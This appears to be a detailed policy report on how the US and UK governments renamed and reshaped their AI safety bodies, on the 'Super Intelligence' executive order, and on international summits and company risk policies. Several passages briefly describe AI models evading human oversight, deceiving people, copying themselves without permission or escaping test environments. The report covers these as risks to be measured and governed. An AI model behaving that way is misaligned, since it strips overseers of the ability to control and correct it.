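On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. The center would continue to test models and share its results inside the government. According to the article, the officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The article relied on unnamed sources and is summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

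The report also described a dispute over who should do the testing. It portrayed the order as a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House in a letter to let the center publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that published results help other researchers and the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna complained in August that the center no longer published its findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The GLM-5.2 report, for example, has no section on political narratives, even though the Action Plan directed the center to study them and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

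The pause was less complete than some accounts suggest. In November 2026 the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). But NIST had released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July. NIST's list also has a later entry on GLM-5.3, as well as a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

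Results on American models are much harder to find, as they were before the pause. Since June 2025 these models have appeared in the center's published evaluations mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. NIST's list includes no full report devoted to an American model in that time, and only a handful of the center's 40 or more evaluations. The pause may therefore have deprived the public of less information than it seemed from the headlines, but it made the center less likely to begin publishing its tests of the models that most Americans use.

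The government has kept the testing framework out of public view. Officials completed it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records in September. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who saw the records, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Later in the autumn the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

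Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret. A developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed account of what a model can attack might help attackers. Neither is a reason to keep the public from knowing what companies have agreed to do.

### Directors, money and the White House

The center lost two directors within four months. In April 2026, the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, after four days in the job. Khanna wrote that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman,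 took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

The center's budget is $10 million a year. OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The Trump administration has cut the staff of CISA, one of the agencies that now lead the testing, by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

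In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of the White House's offices. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department. Both officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics worried that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" serve the public best. Outsiders would struggle to detect interference because they cannot compare a published report with results that stay inside the government. An informal arrangement makes this even harder because it may leave no record of who asked for a change.

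Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the June order did not name the center. A test result is also more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it before a model's release. But Congress could make the center more prominent and keep it independent by giving it its own budget and legal duties, including a duty to publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the center's responsibilities are not in law, and argues that money alone probably would not give it enough authority.

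### Effects of the name and effects of politics

The center's staff compared the prices of Chinese and American models, counted downloads and tested for Chinese Communist Party narratives because Lutnick and the Action Plan had told them to. Under the old instructions, the institute might still have tested DeepSeek's models, but it would have had little reason to measure their market share.

The dispute between officials over who should control testing, together with genuine alarm about Mythos, explains the pause in public reports better than the center's mandate does. Officials ordered the pause a year after the change of name, and the Action Plan had encouraged the center to publish at least some of its results. A concern with security can make secrecy easier to justify, as with the classified tests in the June order, but the British institute also has "security" in its name and kept publishing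 cyber tests of individual models, including American ones. The loss of Burns probably had more to do with Anthropic than with anyone's view of the word "safety".

It is harder to explain why the center has published so little on loss of control. Lutnick's department left autonomous systems out of the mandate, but even with a broader mandate, a body with $10 million and no permanent director would have struggled to match the three British teams that work on the subject. If the center grew with more money and still did not test whether models deceive people or evade oversight, the mandate would be the more likely cause.

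The guide to incidents during training and testing suggests that the mandate's wording does not strictly limit the center's work. Work on AI incidents was already under way in May 2026, when *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented it as a response to the Action Plan's task on preparing for AI failures. That task is not limited to failures caused by hostile actors, so it can include work on a model that escapes from its test environment unprompted.

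## The September 2026 order to say Super Intelligence

After Kyle and Lutnick removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, President Trump changed the government's term for AI itself. In Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September 2026, he told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In federal documents, the new term covers all AI, including spam filters. Researchers already used "superintelligence" for machines that far exceed human ability, and the word is central to the debate about loss of control.

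The same day, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The accord later led the administration to use the word "safety" in its announcements again.

### What the order requires

The White House order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), applies to official letters, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that is not a statute. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that agencies must comply only as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations, contracts, grants and other documents keep their wording unless they are amended.

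In their fact sheet on the order, White House staff also applied the new term to earlier policies. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), Inside the Suits' running log of the change, notes that the fact sheet mentions a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order. The fact sheet also refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies".

Under the oddest clause, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is unclear what this means in practice, but it probably means that staff should not treat the old terms as acceptable alternatives, since an official can hardly ignore a letter because it asks about AI. The drafters couldn't follow the clause strictly themselves, because they defined Super Intelligence as whatever existing law calls "artificial intelligence".

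That definition is provisional. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation defining Super Intelligence, including any changes to the current legal definition of AI. The White House does not seem to have published a draft by early December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition on 6 December. Kratsios may have met the deadline anyway, since he only had to send the draft to the president.

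Kratsios has two main options for the draft, and both have drawbacks. He could keep the broad definition, but federal law would then use "Super Intelligence" for systems that researchers would not call superintelligent. He could instead limit the term to the most capable models, but that would leave agencies with no approved word for ordinary AI, and Congress would have to decide which definition applied in each law that now mentions AI. Wiley expects the choice to affect the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards, among others.

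### Is a spam filter superintelligent?

The borrowed definition is in section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. It covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives set by people, by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Such a system takes in information about its environment, turns it into a model through automated analysis, and uses the model to produce options.

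A simple spam filter meets every part of this definition. People set its objective, which is to keep junk out of an inbox. It takes in messages and counts how often each word appears in mail that users have marked as junk and in mail they have kept. Those counts are its model. Suppose that half of all mail is junk, and that the word "prize" appears in 20% of junk messages but only 1% of the others. When a new message contains "prize", the filter calculates the chance that it is junk:

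0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

That is a prediction. If the filter moves every message that scores above 0.90 to the junk folder, it also makes a decision that changes a virtual environment. Under the order, it is Super Intelligence. (A filter that only blocked a fixed list of addresses would probably not qualify, because it would have no model.)

In research and industry, superintelligence is still mostly hypothetical. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defined it for Giella as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Under the order, the filter counts as Super Intelligence even though it can do only one thing and its user may well be better at it. The biased hiring tool described earlier also counts, though it is worse than a fair-minded recruiter at its only task.

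Trump writes "Super Intelligence", while the industry usually writes "superintelligence", so spelling can distinguish the two meanings in writing. The two terms sound the same in speech, and journalists already ignore the difference in spelling. Giella's headline uses the one-word form, as does the summary of the order in Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, an article for privacy professionals.

The table shows how the meaning of three recent examples changes with the definition. Trump posted his statement on 6 November. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a ban. The draft guidance comes from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra help a system gives someone with a task.

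| Example | With the order's meaning | With the researchers' meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trump is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" | He supports AI in general | He supports building machines that far exceed human ability |
| Sanders wants to ban superintelligence | He would outlaw spam filters | He would outlaw a kind of machine that is still hypothetical |
| NIST wants to measure "SI-driven uplift" | It would measure how much AI helps people | It would measure how much a superhuman machine helps people |

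Trump and Sanders disagree about more than wording, since Sanders also called AI itself a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI. But the two statements in the table are compatible if Trump means AI in general and Sanders means machines that far exceed human ability, because someone could support AI in general and still want to ban such machines.

The confusion matters most in warnings about losing control of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are. If a federal official repeated that warning in the approved vocabulary, readers could wrongly take it as a warning about AI in general or as praise for American technology. Officials no longer have a single word for such a system, so they would have to describe it to avoid being misunderstood.

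The British institute's alignment team also uses "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense. British and American staff tested Kimi K3 together in July. They will have to agree on what the word means if they work together again.

### The administration's reasons

Trump first proposed the new name at the United Nations on 23 September. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc notes that the order mentions no other consultation.

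The White House argued in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the term "artificial intelligence" implies the tools merely copy human thinking. In the order, Trump wrote that frontier systems now go well beyond copying or automating separate parts of human thought.

This is a fair point about the strongest models, but it supports a much narrower order. Trump justified the term by what frontier systems can do, then applied it to every system the law counts as AI. The complaint about "artificial" is even weaker. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, was describing intelligence in machines that people build. "Artificial" can mean made by people, as in "artificial lake," without meaning fake.

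Politico suggested a political motive, describing the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The timing is consistent with that, and Trump has said he wants a more flattering name. The new name would be a strange way to calm people who fear AI, though, because many of them use "superintelligence" for what they fear most.

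### Objections

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, responded within a day by ordering state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly what researchers mean by the term.

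Dickey and Wiley raised a more practical problem. A company may now receive a federal questionnaire about SI while state laws, its contracts and its own policies refer to AI. The two terms cover the same systems for now, so the company only needs a note saying so. If Congress adopts a separate definition of Super Intelligence, staff will have to check which term each rule uses and which systems it covers.

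*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Trump Order Renames "Artificial Intelligence" as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), Trump signed the order at a White House lunch with industry leaders, and none of them objected. WIRED criticised the industry, saying the leaders' silence let Trump present the name as one they had approved.

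Trump has since called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and on 27 October he promised to ban the term soon from "all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) found it unclear whether he meant documents outside the federal government. An executive order directs only the executive branch, so he could not use one to impose "Super Intelligence" on newspapers or companies.

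### How agencies have complied

NIST last edited its topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017, on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. The page's menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework", which can keep its name because it is an existing document. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* page now describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research".

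The White House was slower. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on the government's AI.gov website and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House menu had also changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link to "AI.Gov" remained.

Trump set no deadline for agencies, so a page that still uses "AI" does not necessarily break the order. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) draws on internal documents and meeting recordings that show senior NASA officials pushing staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, which worried some employees.

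Giella found that officials had mostly complied by December, but not consistently. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. When the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", six of the 12 projects it listed for its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

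### The center's second renaming

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), most likely because of the order. The Associated Press was using the new name by 8 November, in an article PBS News published as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department does not seem to have announced the change separately, so the exact date and the document that made it official are unclear. The department did not need permission from Congress to rename the center, because Congress has never written it into law.

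The center's new name adds only one letter to its old abbreviation, CAISI, whereas simply replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" would have produced the "Center for Super Intelligence Standards and Innovation". The "AI" in the abbreviation now stands for "Advancing Innovation", which puts innovation before standards and reverses the order Lutnick chose in 2025.

This renaming does not appear to have changed the center's work or given it a new mandate. The center's November draft on uplift continues the kind of measurement it was already doing. The old vocabulary has also survived outside the government. The Associated Press article's headline called the center the "U.S. center for AI safety" seventeen months after Lutnick had dropped the word "safety".

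### The White House Accord

*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the accord as separate from the order. Trump posted a page signed by him and six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The page was more likely the accord than part of the order, as executive orders carry only the president's signature, though Stanciuc took it to be part of the order.

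Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to a Deadline article that Political Wire summarises. In other words, the companies face no legal penalty if they break it. As of 5 October, Inside the Suits could not find the accord's text on the White House website.

More detail came on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the White House had announced commitments for each company to have an internal safety team and to have hired an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters listed the same companies, except that it named SpaceX, which Musk also runs, instead of xAI.

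The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies also choose the auditors themselves, as they do for their accounts, but financial auditors work to detailed rules that the law backs. How much the accord achieves depends largely on the January standards. ("Internal controls" is a term from accounting for a company's checks on its own conduct, and does not refer to keeping control of AI.)

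The word "safety" returned to the administration's announcements eighteen months after Lutnick dismissed AI safety as a matter of opinion. It now refers to work by companies rather than by a government institute. The commitments, as Reuters reported them, do not specify which risks a safety team must work on. A company could meet the deadline with a team that worked only on misuse and did not test whether its models evade oversight.

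The administration's other statements about risk since September have mostly concerned misuse. In a speech to the United Nations Security Council, Kratsios described American work to test models, coordinate cybersecurity and use law enforcement against harmful uses of SI. Trump has been vaguer. He dismissed almost all guardrails in September, but said in an interview broadcast on 8 November that he did not "mind guardrails" if they did not leave the country far behind. On 4 December he praised the new name again, but said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care.

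Trump has given responsibility for the subject to officials outside the center. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force with four leaders: the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and Pentagon research, and the official who oversees the intelligence agencies. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the center.

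## Summits, international bodies and countries that kept the word safety

The governments hosting the international AI summits stopped calling them safety summits in May 2024, nine months before Peter Kyle renamed the British institute. Several countries kept the name "AI safety institute", and Australia founded a new institute with that name. The European Union used both "safety" and "security" in its guidance for the most powerful models. Chinese has a single word that means both safety and security.

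### Four summits

Britain held the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and called it the AI Safety Summit. South Korea and Britain chaired the AI Seoul Summit the following May. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026. The Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, as Nolan notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The governments at Bletchley had looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no host has used that title since.

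Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed this risk to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which covers misalignment and loss of control. They also wanted governments to address fairness, bias and privacy, but their plan for joint work dealt with frontier AI.

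Governments issued two main texts at Seoul. The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), issued by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. It mentioned neither catastrophe nor loss of control. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which covered loss of control in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. It recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

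The ministers' phrase covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

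The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They asked for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" without specifying the dangers, and the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Most of the text concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use, and inequality between countries.

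Governments dropped the word "safety" from their declaration in Delhi, which does not contain the word "risk" either. At Bletchley, the first summit, they had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks and how to address them. In the closest passage of the Delhi declaration, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recommended voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

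The names of company pledges changed in the same way. The Seoul summit produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their counterpart in India was the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports.

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | The word "safety" | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
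| Bletchley, 2023 | Included | Included | Main subject | Both joined |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | Absent | Absent | One of three goals | Both joined |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "Severe risks" | Included, in detail | One of three goals | Both joined |
| Paris, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Used, but not explained | Neither joined |
| Delhi, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Both joined |

Critics found the Delhi declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). The number of governments involved may be part of the reason, because larger groups usually have to settle for vaguer wording. Fifty-eight countries signed in Paris and 87 endorsed the Delhi text. But in Seoul, 27 countries agreed on a detailed description of loss of control a day after a smaller group of leaders had left it out. Hosts and drafters also chose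 which subjects to raise.

### Vance's speech and the refusals to sign

JD Vance made his remark about "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day the summit closed. Tech Brew (2025), like Axios, reported it alongside Britain's renaming of its institute. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, which had been in the title of the first summit. He acknowledged that safety concerns would not disappear, but wanted governments to focus on the opportunities and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

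China, France and Australia were among the countries that signed the joint statement, and Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government gave no comparable explanation, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its reasons.

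The two governments therefore seem to have refused for different reasons. Vance thought other governments worried too much about risk, while Britain wanted them to take one group of risks more seriously. Kyle's speech in Munich three days later fits the British explanation, though British officials may also have wanted to please Washington.

Both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later. The Paris signatories had committed themselves to United Nations talks on AI governance, and had raised gender equality and sustainability. The Delhi text has none of these and includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty". For the Trump administration, those differences probably mattered at least as much as the word "safety".

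### The network of institutes

The summits also led to a network of government testing bodies. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched it at the Seoul summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Leaders there had endorsed cooperation in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024).

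The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST described it as an effort "to advance the science of AI safety". Before the meeting, the members announced a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, the findings of their first joint test, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

Elizabeth Kelly's departure from the American institute left the network without a chair. In July 2025 the members elected Oliver Ilott, who then directed the British institute, as Goo reported in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* (2025). That month the members also published their third joint testing exercise, on AI agents. The EU's AI Office helped run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

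That December, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They agreed on the change at a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became the network's coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the change from a draft document that described a "re-focus" of priorities. The British government confirmed it a day later in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (UK government). The members are still Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

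The British announcement does not identify who proposed the change. The American center is the most likely candidate, though the evidence is circumstantial. It hosted the San Diego meeting, Howard Lutnick had already removed "safety" from the center's name, and Michael Kratsios had called for NIST to return to measurement science. The other members also had to accept the new name, and they may have preferred neutral wording to losing the Americans.

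The British and American governments describe the network's purpose differently. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said its mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials wrote that they took part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". They also credited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with founding the network in November 2024, but that was the work of the old institute, which the center replaced the following June.

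### What the network's members do now

Since the renaming, the members have worked mainly on how to test AI well. Early in 2026 they agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, publish their methods, report uncertainty and take account of different languages and cultures. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions that the members and companies had not agreed on. One was whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluators do not always measure risk.

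The members of the network (NAAIMES) completed their first full guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, often with one language model grading another's answers. *Best Practice* advises them to look for the conditions under which a model performs best, check automated grades against human judgement, and watch for models that saw the test questions during training.

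This advice would improve almost any test, including one for dangerous abilities. But the authors left several kinds of test outside the document's scope:

- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- tests of AI agents, though much of the advice also applies to them;
- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

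The tests most relevant to loss of control are propensity tests, which evaluators need to find out whether a model tends to deceive people, and agent tests, which they need to find out whether it could act on that tendency over many steps. The paper says the network might cover the omitted subjects later, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises particular attention to agents next. The members may therefore have left these subjects out because they chose to begin with automated tests, which are the simplest for a new evaluator to run.

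The guidance also uses a hiring tool as an example. NAAIMES explains that a company might want the tool to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out weak ones. The example is about the employer's business objectives and does not mention discrimination.

Before the network changed its name, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a joint test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) attributes that safety test to the network under its new name.

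### Countries that kept or adopted "safety"

Members of the network did not have to rename their own institutes. In July 2026 the British institute was still listing publications by the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) records that Australia contributed to the network's guidance through the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Australian government had announced that institute in November 2025, nine months after Britain renamed its own. By then, two of Australia's close allies had already dropped the word "safety".

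Japan and South Korea opened AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and India announced one in January 2025. All three institutes probably still have those names, since their governments have not publicised a change, whereas Britain and the United States publicised theirs. Although India used "safety" in its institute's name, the declaration from the summit it later hosted did not contain the word.

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA, from its French initials) two weeks before Kyle's Munich speech. The word *sécurité* in the French name can mean either safety or security, depending on the context. For example, *sécurité routière* means road safety. The English translation may therefore make France's choice look closer to Britain's than it is.

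### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim version, which ministers welcomed in Seoul, was called the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The shorter title first appeared on the first full edition in January 2025, which Kyle cited in Munich, and the 2026 edition kept it.

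The 2026 International AI Safety Report divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society. Malfunctions include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, and the effects on society are those on jobs and people's autonomy. The report gives governments evidence but does not recommend particular policies, which makes it easier for them to accept a full account of risks they might not agree to act on.

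The report's secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute, so a "security" institute helps produce the best-known international review of AI safety. The 2026 edition came out about two weeks before governments met in Delhi, but they did not mention it in their declaration. Others still draw on it. For example, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy website, cites it in arguing that current tests of AI fall short.

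### Both words in the European code

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, five weeks after Lutnick replaced the US AI Safety Institute. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models is called "Safety and Security".

The two words have separate meanings there. Safety measures reduce the dangers of a model's behaviour and use, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. Security measures protect the model, including its weights, from theft and tampering. The British government used the words in a similar way in 2023.

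Companies that sign the chapter agree to assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The European list explicitly includes loss of control, which Lutnick's department had just left out of the American center's mandate. Discrimination is not one of the four, though other parts of EU law deal with it. NAAIMES notes that the code also requires evaluations under the chapter to show that their results are valid within the test, hold outside it, and can be reproduced.

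The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, so companies have a stronger reason to test for loss of control than any summit declaration gives them. The American center might oppose the code, since it has orders to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

### One word in Chinese

Chinese normally uses the same word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security", so a literal translation gives the AI Safety Institute and the AI Security Institute the same name. Chinese writers reporting the British renaming have to explain the two English words before they can explain what changed.

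Xingyu Zhao, a researcher at Wuhan University's school of cyber science and engineering, opened the May 2026 paper *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*) with this example. Zhao (2026) proposes keeping 安全 for safety and using 安保 (*anbao*) for security. 安保 already appears in Chinese diplomacy and public administration, where it refers to guarding people and property. Zhao also considered 安防 (*anfang*), but it suggests burglar alarms and video surveillance, so it poorly suits cryptography or the protection of model weights.

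Like Qi and colleagues, Zhao separates harm done by a system from harm done to it, and gives an example of what can go wrong when one word covers both. In the example, a carmaker argues that its driverless car has a safeguard for every known hazard. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road, so the safety argument fails because of a security flaw. If the review documents use 安全 for both kinds of problem, reviewers may recheck the list of hazards and never ask how the carmaker verifies its updates.

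Zhao considers the strongest objection to be that the existing usage is too well established to change. China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law both have 安全 in their titles, as do many technical standards. Zhao would leave official names alone and use 安保 only in new papers, textbooks and engineering documents, with a note at first use. Zhao answers the complaint that 安保 does not sound like a computing term by saying that "firewall" and "sandbox" did not either.

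The proposal would help engineers but would not fully solve the problem of translating the British name. Kyle used "security" largely to mean national security, which in Chinese is 国家安全 and so contains the old word, 安全. If a translator called the British body an institute for AI 安保, Chinese readers might think it mainly guards AI systems against attackers. They would have little reason to expect research on loss of control, which can happen without an attacker and would still be called 安全.

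The change in summit vocabulary is just as hard to see in Chinese, because 安全 can mean both the "safety" of the Bletchley declaration and the "security" of the Delhi declaration. China endorsed both declarations, and could do so without changing its terms in Chinese. To find out whether governments had changed their minds, a Chinese reader would have to compare the risks that governments listed, which is also the better method in English.

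### A general shift or an Anglo-American one?

The United States and the United Kingdom were the main countries to take "safety" out of an existing institute's name. The United States has gone furthest. NIST said it renamed its research consortium because of "newly expanded goals" that include innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026). Canada, Singapore and Australia, all close partners of both countries, did not do the same.

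The summits' turn away from safety was wider than the renaming of the American and British institutes, and it began earlier, in Seoul, while Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak were in office. France and India chose the names "Action" and "Impact" for the summits they hosted, and their statements gave most space to investment, access and development. Many poorer countries had joined by then, and a government whose citizens have little access to AI has good reason to put access first. American pressure cannot explain all of this, although it may have shaped the Delhi text.

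The network's renaming is an intermediate case. All ten members accepted the new name, but the two that had already renamed their own institutes hosted the decisive meeting and took over coordination.

American policy is also less uniform than the names suggest. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* points to bipartisan support in Washington for some AI safety measures, the Trump administration's retention of Biden-era policies on high-risk uses, and growing activity by the states. Still, the United States and Britain have more influence over the field than most countries, because most of the leading AI companies are American and the British institute has the largest government testing team. Singapore has kept "safety" in its institute's name but depends on foreign companies for access to the most capable models.

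## The words AI companies use for their missions, teams and risk policies

The largest American AI companies did not replace "safety" with "security" when the British and American governments did. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, and Anthropic removed from its website some of the promises it made to the White House in 2023. But by the end of 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had each published a risk policy that names misalignment or loss of control. In the same period OpenAI and Anthropic made some of their promises depend on what their competitors do.

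### OpenAI's mission statement

American non-profits describe their mission to the Internal Revenue Service every year. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gives its mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return, which became public in November 2025, omits "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gives the mission as to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change, and Fortune (2026) reported it.

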